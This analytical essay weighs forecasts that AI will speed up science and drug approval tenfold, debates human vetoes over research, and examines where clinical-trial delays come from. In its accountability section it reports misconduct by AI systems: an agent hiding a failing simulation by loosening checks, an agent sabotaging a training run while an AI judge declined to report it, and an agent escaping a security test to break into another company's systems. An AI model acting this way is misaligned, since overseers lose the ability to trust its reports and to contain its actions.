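The argument uses a model in which research effort has diminishing returns, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Making progress ten times faster therefore takes far more than ten times the effort. Under this model, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Even in the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years.

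They acknowledge that this calculation counts only thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten. The resulting requirement, 10,000-fold, is still only a thousandth of what the conservative scenario supplies.

The argument depends heavily on the extra factor of ten, which is assumed rather than derived. The assumption is that more thinking can always compensate for the limits imposed by physical experiments. In Jones's model with strong bottlenecks, progress instead approaches a ceiling, and the size of the surplus doesn't show which view is correct.

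MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think the ceiling is high. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They could reuse existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Society would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories, where people would do the manual work under AI direction at first and robots would do it later.

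Their most persuasive reason is that overall progress is an average, so the slowest field does not hold back the rest. A century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields even if medicine made none. This makes their forecast easier to believe than Amodei's, but much less relevant to patients. They list drug development among the areas where progress would be less explosive, and human drug trials among the experiments that are hard to speed up.

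### Whether institutions give way

Amodei states the third claim most clearly in the interview with Patel. He says that in rich countries, when something makes a lot of money and is clearly the best option available, "it's actually hard for the regulatory system to stop it". He reports that some large companies cut short their usual purchasing procedures to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Big companies still adopted it many months later than startups did, because it had to pass legal, security and compliance checks. Amodei is describing a product his own company sells, and a mistake is far less serious for a purchasing department than for a drug regulator.

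His other example is American sales of advanced chips to China. He opposes the sales on national security grounds, believes that almost everyone in Congress agrees in principle, and thinks the sales continue because of the money at stake. If he is right, commercial pressure can overcome an approval step whether or not the step protects anyone. The example supports his forecast that institutions will yield, but gives no reason to expect them to remove only the steps that protect no one.

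For a new drug, the claim also depends on the one about better drugs. A regulator will relax its procedure only after seeing the benefit, which usually requires a trial. The benefit of a cure that rescues dying patients within days could be clear without one, but the benefit of a drug that prevents dementia in twenty years' time could not.

Amodei doesn't expect institutions to adapt without help. He tells Patel that the drug pipeline "will get jammed up", and in the June 2026 essay he writes that AI will overload it without reform. This fits his remark about profitable products if money makes it hard for a regulator to refuse a drug but doesn't speed up the regulator's reviews. He also worries about poor countries, where markets often fail to deliver existing treatments. Polio, for example, persists in remote places decades after the vaccine, although he considers this the hardest case and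 notes that new medicines generally do reach patients once companies have developed them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against expecting capable AI to shorten the human steps by default. They ask readers to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development, so serious mistakes would be more likely. AI advisers might help, but human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. They want governments to remove needless obstacles to their own use of AI and to improve slow institutions before technological change accelerates, because there may be no time afterwards.

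### Statements from the second half of 2026

In a July 2026 interview with the medical news outlet STAT, Amodei conceded that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research. The last two reasons lie outside the AI system, where Narayanan and Kapoor would look for them. But in August he repeated the forecast of a tenfold speed-up and said he expected early signs of progress within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

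The clearest change concerned the development of AI itself. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that in September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time making AI safe. Such a slowdown would delay the start of his 5 to 10 years but not lengthen them. He wants slower approval for powerful AI and faster approval for the drugs it helps discover. His reasoning is that AI brings dangers nobody has handled before, while drug regulators may be guarding against weak and risky drugs that AI will make less common.

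Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, also added a qualification in September. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of good training data will slow the early stages of AI improving itself, perhaps making each step take 50 percent longer, but argues that progress would still accelerate. The analysis covers AI research and does not address the pace of clinical trials.

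Amodei said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The video was released on November 10, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. His 2024 essay had estimated that, on an aggressive timeline, most diseases would be defeated in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. The new deadline falls at the end of that window.

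## The view that people should keep the decisions

Many scientists would object to letting machines choose experiments, check results and approve drugs, even if machines could soon do these things well and faster than people. They worry about what people would stop understanding, who would answer for mistakes, how young scientists would learn, and whether faster research would produce more knowledge.

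People could keep three different powers. If they keep a veto, nothing goes ahead until a person approves it, so every result waits. If they set the goals of research, perhaps once a year, machines can do the rest. If they only study results after others have begun to use them, they add no delay. Readers can easily mistake an argument for one of these powers as support for another.

### Answers without understanding

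On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

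The medallists argue that famous problems were useful landmarks because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could go into a textbook. Solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. With AI, a problem can be solved without that understanding following, because a company can rush to announce a solution and nobody may extract the ideas from it. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground".

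In “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”, the medallists call on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address the problem urgently. They do not ask for a veto or propose how to address it. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticises the lack of a proposal in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to change what institutions reward.

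In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding can come after use. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they do not fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In medicine, Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971. A rule that people must understand how a drug works before using it would have kept aspirin from patients for 72 years.

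Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people cannot neatly separate understanding from usefulness, because those who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. This is a good reason for the people who choose research questions to understand the field, but not for holding back a particular result while they catch up.

Studying results afterwards does not repair every harm, though. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao writes that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians have a reason to keep promising ideas secret. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of doing this to his work on equations related to Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI denied having had access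 to his work. A veto on publishing finished proofs would come too late to prevent this harm. To prevent it, companies would have to agree which problems to leave alone, or at least how to credit the people already working on them.

Mathematicians also disagree about the medallists' account of the purpose of mathematics. Michael Harris, who co-wrote the earlier Leiden Declaration, shares their view. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) calls expanding human understanding the field's primary goal. But Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, declined to sign the September declaration partly because of this account. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He does not want to tell the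 second group, which includes him, that their temperament is wrong.

### Learning by doing the work

Gowers does agree with the medallists that people learn from thinking about a problem even if they fail to solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out whole-number solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He began with cubes and looked at the gaps between them:

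- the cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- the gaps between them are 7, 19, 37, 61
- the gaps between those are 12, 18, 24
- the next gaps are 6 and 6

He noticed that nth powers always end in a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove the theorem, but when he later studied polynomials he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers did not know this. A beginner can therefore learn as much from a solved problem as from an open one, provided they do not look up the answer. A young researcher's career, however, depends on being first. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts that a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof about gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. If those results had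 come a week earlier, she would have learned just as much from her work but might have had nothing to publish.

In laboratories, the worry is about losing judgement that textbooks do not teach. In his paper on abundant machine reasoning, DeBardeleben describes a senior scientist asking a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and interpret the results. After enough failed runs and imperfect data, the junior scientist can recognise when a result is odd. If agents do the routine work, junior scientists will no longer pick up that sense by doing it. DeBardeleben cites payroll data that show a widening employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The researchers who compiled the data do not claim that AI caused the gap.

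One remedy he mentions, from aviation and nuclear control, is to keep selected "manual gates" in an automated process so that people continue to practise essential skills. But trainees could also practise without delaying the process, by analysing the same data as the agent, without seeing its answer, while the agent's result moves on. AI can also teach, by inventing problems at the right level, planting errors for a student to find and explaining mistakes at any hour. It is less able to substitute for hands-on practice on an unpredictable instrument, where trainees would compete with automated experiments for time.

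The harder problem is paying for training, because laboratories have trained junior scientists partly to get work done. Once a machine does that work more cheaply, somebody has to fund training for its own sake. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and other mathematicians want more human-centred teaching and stronger oral examinations. These changes would take up teachers' time without delaying discoveries. The training argument therefore supports a human veto only indirectly, on the grounds that people who have never done the work would judge it poorly.

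### Who answers for a mistake

Responsibility provides a more direct argument for a veto. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that giving an AI agent control of a task does not make it answerable for the outcome. A scientist who misuses authority can lose a job or a reputation, and knowing this affects how the scientist acts. An agent has no career to protect, and although engineers can retrain it or shut it down after a failure, DeBardeleben considers this maintenance, which does not deter the agent as the threat of dismissal deters a person. He expects many AI systems to outperform many people on many tasks, and does not assume that people are more reliable.

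He gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could loosen the tolerance that determines when a calculation is accurate enough, add artificial damping, or remove the diagnostic that reveals the problem. Any of these might make the simulation finish while hiding evidence that its physics is wrong. A scientist could do the same, but would know that colleagues might find out.

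One reply is that companies can be held responsible for their machines. People don't expect an autopilot to accept blame, because the manufacturer or the airline can face legal action. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, proposes requiring AI developers to show that their systems are robust, and requiring both developers and the organisations that use the systems to monitor them and report failures. These duties would apply whether or not a person had approved each decision.

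DeBardeleben accepts much of this reply, but liability mostly takes effect after the harm, and something has to stop a bad action beforehand. He proposes that no process should be the only approver and auditor of an action it suggests. The second check can come from a person or an independent system, so even his argument does not always require a human. But independence is hard to establish. In simulated experiments by Anthropic, an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that shared its objection declined to report it. Until someone shows that two models fail in different ways, a human check has an advantage, provided the person actually examines the case.

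In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days, too many for a person to examine each one. At 30 seconds per action, the review would have taken 147 hours. The decisions that mattered were three that OpenAI had made earlier. It had told the agent to attempt advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on a barrier that failed. A person with a veto could have examined those three decisions properly.

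A veto can also harm people when the approver is too cautious, because patients go without treatment while they wait. Suppose a new drug has a 90 percent chance of saving 100 lives a month and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a month's review would reveal which. On average, 90 people would die during the review whom the drug could have saved. The review is therefore worthwhile only if the dangerous drug would have killed more than 900 people before anyone withdrew it. That is unlikely for a drug whose harms appear quickly and stop when treatment stops. But a month's delay would be a small price for reviewing an engineered organism that nobody could recall. Responsibility is therefore a good reason for a veto over actions that could do serious and irreversible harm, but a much weaker reason for one over actions that people can undo.

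### Choosing what research is for

Some decisions belong with people because evidence alone cannot settle them. The physicist Alvin Weinberg (1964), then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, discussed one such decision in *Criteria for scientific choice*, at a time when government spending on science was growing quickly. He asked how a government should choose between fields such as high-energy physics and oceanography, which may have nothing in common except the source of their funding. He concluded that the government needed a "scale of values".

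Weinberg divided the criteria for setting funding priorities into internal and external ones, as Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* explains. The internal criteria are whether a field is ready for progress and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are technological, scientific and social merit. In *Two open letters* (1964), the physicist Victor Weisskopf disagreed with Weinberg on another point but accepted the three external criteria.

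Better analysis does not remove the need to choose how much each criterion should count. In a made-up example, a panel scores oceanography 8 for technological merit, 3 for scientific merit and 6 for social merit, and gives particle physics 3, 9 and 4. With equal weights, oceanography wins by 17 points to 16. If scientific merit counts double, particle physics wins by 25 to 20. AI might make all six scores more accurate, but the panel would still have to decide whether scientific merit should count double. For this reason DeBardeleben, who draws on Weinberg, wants every rule for ranking proposals to have an institution that owns it and a record of its changes.

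An AI system could estimate the weights by asking the public what it wants, but someone would still have to decide whose answers count and what to do when a majority wants to neglect a rare disease. In a democracy, people can vote out a government that makes these decisions badly.

This is the best argument for having people choose the goals, and choosing them takes little time. A funder can decide once how much weight to give each goal and let machines apply those weights to thousands of proposals. The main difficulty is that people often discover what they value only when they see a particular case, so the funder would have to check some of the rankings and revise the weights. That is still far less work than approving every experiment.

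### More papers and no more progress

The fourth argument is that, even if speed is the goal, removing people might not achieve it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

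Scientific progress is hard to measure, so researchers combine several kinds of evidence. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, the scientists rated recent ones about as important as old ones, despite the enormous growth in research. Matt Clancy found that the share of prizewinning discoveries published in the previous 20 years fell from 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2015. Great discoveries could have become rarer, or committees could be taking longer to recognise them. Another measure uses citations to identify "disruptive" papers, but it misses AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

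These figures are good evidence that progress per paper has fallen, but they do not establish that the growing number of papers caused the slowdown. The remaining discoveries may be harder to make. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains only part of the slowdown, because new tools keep opening fields with easy discoveries of their own. They put more weight on scientists' limited attention. Chu and Evans found that as a field publishes more papers, attention concentrates on those that are already well known. Researchers who need publications to keep their jobs then have good reason to avoid unusual ideas.

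AI could make the attention problem worse by helping everyone write more papers. It could also spread mistakes, since errors in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI. A 2026 *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues, cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, found that AI tools expand scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. But the attention problem exists because human readers tire, so an AI system that read every paper and picked out the neglected ones could relieve it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want AI to find errors and reproduce results.

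Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that accurate AI predictions could prolong bad theories. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' movements well with Earth-centred models, adding small circles called epicycles whenever the predictions failed. In Kapoor and Narayanan's account, the Sun-centred model won because it was simpler, not because it was more accurate. However, Copernicus needed epicycles too, and accuracy did matter once Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses. Galileo's observations of Venus also contradicted the old Earth-centred model. Still, Kepler had to look for a better theory when existing ones already gave usable predictions, and a research system that rewards only prediction might not fund that search.

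A human veto would add another bottleneck. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, funders and universities should instead change what they reward, by paying for synthesis, error detection and risky ideas. That is a choice of goals, and it would be worth making even if researchers did not use AI.

### AI scientists in reformed institutions

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They want AI to do much more of science, but within institutions that people have redesigned to check the results and assign responsibility. Some of them built Denario, a team of AI agents that found, without help, the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity consistent. They expect such systems to take over the work of extending and recombining existing ideas, which accounts for perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers. People would invent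 new concepts and decide which possibilities matter.

Their reforms would give people all three powers. Funders would support unusual methods so that research groups using the same AI models didn't all converge on the same ideas. Journals would use software to check code, statistics and citations, leaving human referees free to judge the ideas. A person would have to authorise any physical experiment that an AI system initiates, any irreversible intervention, and the release of any agent that can modify itself. People would still be the ones to work out what a machine's discovery means.

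The requirement that a person approve physical experiments is too broad if it applies to each one. At one minute per approval, a person would have spent 600 hours authorising the 36,000 reaction mixtures that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks tested, and one bad mixture wastes only a few drops of liquid. A single approval for the whole campaign, with limits on ingredients and quantities, would protect people about as well. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out what effective authorisation looks like in a working laboratory.

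They also say that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human". This claim about ability could turn out to be false, and any case for human control that depends on it would then fail. Weinberg's argument does not depend on ability, because a public that pays for research is entitled to choose its aims even if a machine can think of better questions. But the public would increasingly need machines to explain the options, and people who understood little of the science would find it hard to tell when the explanation had already determined their choice.

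## Drug approval: how much delay comes from rules and how much from biology

New medicines provide the most evidence for debating the three views, because the law requires most of the approvals and agencies publish the dates. Delays caused by rules are hard to separate from delays caused by biology. A trial that counts fractures has to wait for bones to break, but a regulator decides whether the company must count fractures or may measure bone density instead.

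### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a candidate drug on cells and animals. Before giving the drug to people in the United States, the company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND. The application describes the animal results, how the company makes the drug, and its plan for the first trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

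Those 30 days of decision time are a small part of the wait. According to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services for speeding up trials, an average of 380 days pass between a company's request for a preparatory meeting with the FDA and its application. Companies can wait in a queue for the meeting for up to 60 of those days. Some of the rest is biological time, because a drug's effects on animals take a while to appear. But companies that are unsure of the rules also run tests the FDA does not ask for. Some submit more than six months of data on how well the drug keeps, although data covering the length of the first trial would be enough. Clearer instructions could remove this delay, even though it looks like a natural limit because the drug has to be stored for the whole period.

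An ethics board must also approve the trial, and each hospital must agree a contract and a budget with the company. HHS puts the extra delay at up to 13 months, most of it queueing and negotiation. Some boards don't start reading until the FDA's 30-day review is over. In multi-site trials without federal funding, every site's board may review the same plan, and HHS sees no benefit to participants from this repetition. But HHS wants reform, and it does not report how often a second board caught something the first had missed. Still, the case that this delay protects anyone is weaker than for any other delay in the approval process.

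Phase 1 tests safety, usually in 100 or fewer healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug in 100 to 500 patients, and Phase 3 usually in thousands, to weigh its benefits against its risks (*What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?*). *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives durations for 2011 to 2020 of 2.3 years for Phase 1, 3.6 years for Phase 2, 3.3 years for Phase 3 and 1.3 years for regulatory review.

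Biology accounts for only part of the time each phase takes. Companies also have to find patients, and between phases they analyse results, raise money and plan the next trial. Recruitment is slow partly because suitable patients are scarce and partly because they often aren't asked to take part. HHS cites a study in which fewer than 5 percent of cancer patients were treated in a trial, although more than 70 percent were willing to be.

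After Phase 3 the company applies to sell the drug, and the FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to fund faster reviews, and 9.9 months after 2012. Because the wait fell by almost two thirds after the agency got more money, much of it was probably time spent in a queue. But Congress made other changes too. For example, a 2012 law removed the requirement that drugs on some fast routes show an added benefit over existing treatments, so some of the time saved may have come from lower requirements.

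Approval is not the end, since doctors and insurers still have to change what they do, but it is where the published clocks stop.

### Twelve years, shortened in different ways

Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, timed 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs that used no expedited programme took a median of 7.2 years from the IND to the application to sell the drug, and 8.3 years from the IND to approval, or roughly seven years in trials and one in review.

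The time before trials is harder to estimate and varies widely. Marty Makary, who ran the FDA until May 2026, estimated that the whole process takes ten to twelve years, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. If it takes twelve, that leaves four years for everything before the first volunteer. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 5.1 years from first financing to Phase 1 among nine companies, but a quarter took more than nine years and another quarter had started trials before their first financing.

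| What changes | Before trials | In trials | In review | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Review takes no time at all | 4 | 7 | 0 | 11 | 1.09 |
| AI cuts the work before trials to one year | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1.33 |
| Trials take 45 percent less time | 4 | 3.85 | 1 | 8.85 | 1.36 |
| Both of the last two | 1 | 3.85 | 1 | 5.85 | 2.05 |

The 45 percent comes from Makary, who said that paperwork and administration take up about that share of the time between Phase 1 and the application. The speed-up of 1.36 is a ceiling for this reform, because it assumes that all of this work delays the trial and that all of it can be removed. Paperwork done while patients are still taking the drug, for example, does not delay the trial. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, forecast a smaller cut of 20 to 40 percent in trial duration, which gives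 a speed-up of between 1.13 and 1.30.

The two cuts together speed up the process by more than the product of their separate speed-ups (1.33 × 1.36 = 1.81), because shortening one stage makes the other a larger share of the remaining time. People who want AI to speed up medicine therefore have a strong reason to care about contracts and ethics boards. But even if discovery and review took no time and the paperwork disappeared, 3.85 years of trials would remain, and the process would be about three times faster. Any larger speed-up would require shorter trials.

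### Likelier to work, but no quicker to test

Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster and cheaper trials, thinks that people who expect this confuse a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If AI raised that to 20 percent, companies would run five programmes for each approved drug instead of ten, which would save them a lot of money. But each successful drug would take as long as before, because the company would still have to recruit patients, ship samples, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome.

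Her evidence is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, whose response to a drug predicts the human response well. In Phase 3 trials, 83.7 percent of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 57.8 percent of drugs in general. This high success rate has not been enough to attract many companies, and only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so a trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

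A rough calculation shows where those numbers come from, and also where Teslo's argument is weaker. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the sample-size rule for comparing two equal groups becomes

patients per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / (difference in risk)²

where p is the average risk across the two groups. Suppose 2 percent of untreated patients would break a hip within three years and a drug prevents 30 percent of those fractures. The risks are then 2 percent and 1.4 percent, and the trial needs about 7,400 people per group, or nearly 15,000 in all. A drug that prevented every hip fracture would need about 400 per group. Alternatively, the company could enrol the full 15,000 and, if the drug worked immediately, have its answer in about two months.

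Osteoporosis is therefore good evidence that a trial can be slow even when the drug is likely to succeed. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which depends on drugs with large effects. Even with such a drug, bone takes months to strengthen, and doctors would learn little from two months of data about the safety of a drug that patients take for years.

Evidence from cancer drugs also suggests that quality and speed are connected. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compares drugs developed for selected groups of patients with other cancer drugs. The personalised drugs spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, compared with 93.5 months for the others, while review took about six months for both. The shorter trials make sense, because a drug tested only on the people it suits should show a bigger effect. But the comparison covers only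 61 drugs, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the outcomes their trials measured.

The quickest way to shorten an osteoporosis trial would be to measure bone density, which responds sooner than the fracture rate. Getting bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint took 12 years. Teslo attributes the delay to three obstacles other than the science: the trial data were scattered among companies, few funders had a reason to pay for an endpoint that every rival could then use, and the regulatory procedure was long and opaque. AI could have helped with the analysis, but someone still had to persuade competitors to pool their data. Caution explains only part of the delay, though regulators have reason to be careful, since some surrogates have badly misled doctors.

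Slow trials also influence which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. About 92 percent of blood cancer approvals relied on quick surrogate endpoints, compared with about half of solid tumour approvals, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner would raise investment by between 7 and 23 percent. If AI improves drugs while trials stay slow, companies may favour diseases whose trials give quick results and neglect ageing and dementia.

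Investors have a partial answer to Teslo. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* accepts that trials are the main reason drugs keep getting more expensive, and cites a government estimate that work before trials accounts for only 7 percent of what companies spend. But small companies, which submit roughly two thirds of new Phase 1 trials, often sell a drug to a large company after Phase 2. Work before trials is about 30 percent of their costs up to the sale, so cheaper discovery would bring many more candidates into human testing. It is less clear that patients would get more medicines, because the large companies that run Phase 3 trials can afford only a limited number of them.

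Teslo also worries that AI needs data from people to design good drugs, but most of its training data come from cells and animals. Small early trials produce the human data, so delays in starting Phase 1 slow improvements to the AI as well as development of the drug.

### Starting on notification

In Australia, most early trials can start without the regulator's approval. A research ethics committee, which includes or consults clinicians and toxicologists, reviews the science and the safety. The company then notifies the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which can inspect or stop a trial but does not repeat the committee's review. Teslo would like the United States to adopt this system for most first trials of conventional drugs and to keep prior approval for riskier ones, such as new gene therapies.

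She estimates that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones, but her source is informal interviews with people in the industry. HHS reports that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of the final plan. Removing the FDA's 30-day review would save only 30 days, so most of any advantage must come from elsewhere, probably from a lighter application that is quicker to prepare and from ethics committees that don't wait for somebody else to finish.

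Neither Teslo nor HHS compares how many volunteers are harmed under each system, a comparison that would settle whether the second review protects people. A second review does not guarantee safety. The British regulator and an ethics committee both approved a 2006 London trial in which six healthy volunteers received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure. Waiting a few hours after dosing the first volunteer would probably have spared the other five.

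### Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug in Phase 3

In 2019, Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, began the project that led to rentosertib. Its software identified a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then helped design a molecule to block the protein. The company had its candidate by February 2021. That November, after a fast two and a half years, it gave the drug to the first healthy volunteers, in Australia.

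The trials have gone at a more usual pace. A Phase 2a trial started in China in mid-2023, and Insilico announced the main results in November 2024. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial had 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short.

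Insilico Medicine announced the start of rentosertib's Phase 3 trial on July 7, 2026 (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The first patient took the drug on September 9, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start, if all goes well.

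That would put approval in late 2029 or 2030, roughly eight to nine years after the first human dose. The median in Wong and colleagues' sample was 8.3 years for drugs without expedited programmes and 7.0 for drugs with them. The FDA has also given rentosertib orphan status, which is for drugs that treat rare diseases. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports a typical trial time of 7.2 years for such drugs, excluding review. AI seems to have saved time before the trials but not since they began. The whole project would be about 1.1 times as fast as the twelve-year path in the table.

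Biology accounts for little of the remaining time. The Phase 2a and Phase 3 treatment periods add up to 64 weeks, or about 15 percent of the time between the first human dose and the expected approval. The 22 months between the Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 dose are longer than the treatment each Phase 3 patient will receive. Some of the rest is necessary, because the company could not sensibly plan Phase 3 before seeing the Phase 2a results, and people with a rare disease take time to find. But much of it consists of recruiting, raising money, negotiating and planning, where a better-organised system could save years without shortening anyone's follow-up.

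Median survival with this disease is three to four years, about as long as the wait from the start of Phase 3 to approval, so many patients who are ill when Phase 3 starts die before the drug is approved.

### What regulators have changed, and what they only expect

In Wong and colleagues' sample, drugs that used at least one of the FDA's expedited programmes spent 6.0 years in trials, compared with 7.2 years. The programmes select drugs that treat serious diseases and often show early promise, so they may not explain the whole difference.

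HHS (2026) launched Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026, partly in response to competition from China. A few parts took effect immediately. The FDA published a clearer list of the manufacturing data it wants before a first trial and opened a contact centre to answer companies' questions. It expects companies to save 6 to 12 months if they submit only what they need to. Even if they saved a full year, the twelve-year path would be only 9 percent faster.

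The main experiment is a pilot that pairs drug companies with hospitals, research firms or advisers who help prepare the IND, while the FDA reviews each part as it becomes ready. The FDA (2026) took applications until October 30. It expects to choose eight to ten pairs by December 18, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*. In RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, the agency's acting head describes significant interest, but that doesn't show that the pilot saves time. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a law firm's analysis written when the FDA proposed the pilot, warned that the time companies spend working with a partner could cancel out the time they gain. The 30-day review clock still starts only when the application is complete.

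The FDA is only considering a rule that would give each multi-site trial a single ethics board, as most federally funded multi-site research already has. Of these reforms, this one has made the least progress, even though it addresses the delay that is hardest to defend.

A draft guideline on proof of effectiveness could matter more. Companies have traditionally needed two convincing trials, but the draft lists one trial plus confirmatory evidence as the first option. Under the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The FDA therefore wants the single trial to be highly persuasive or the supporting evidence to be strong, with exceptions for some serious or rare diseases. But Ropes & Gray point out that the agency has already approved many new drugs on one main trial, so the draft may mostly describe existing practice.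 Companies can also run two trials at the same time, in which case dropping one reduces the expense and the number of patients needed more than it reduces the delay.

Regulators can't fix a badly planned trial. HHS cites a finding that 45 percent of changes to trial plans were at least partly avoidable. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), an executive at a company that simulates trials with AI says that regulatory speed isn't the same as scientific success.

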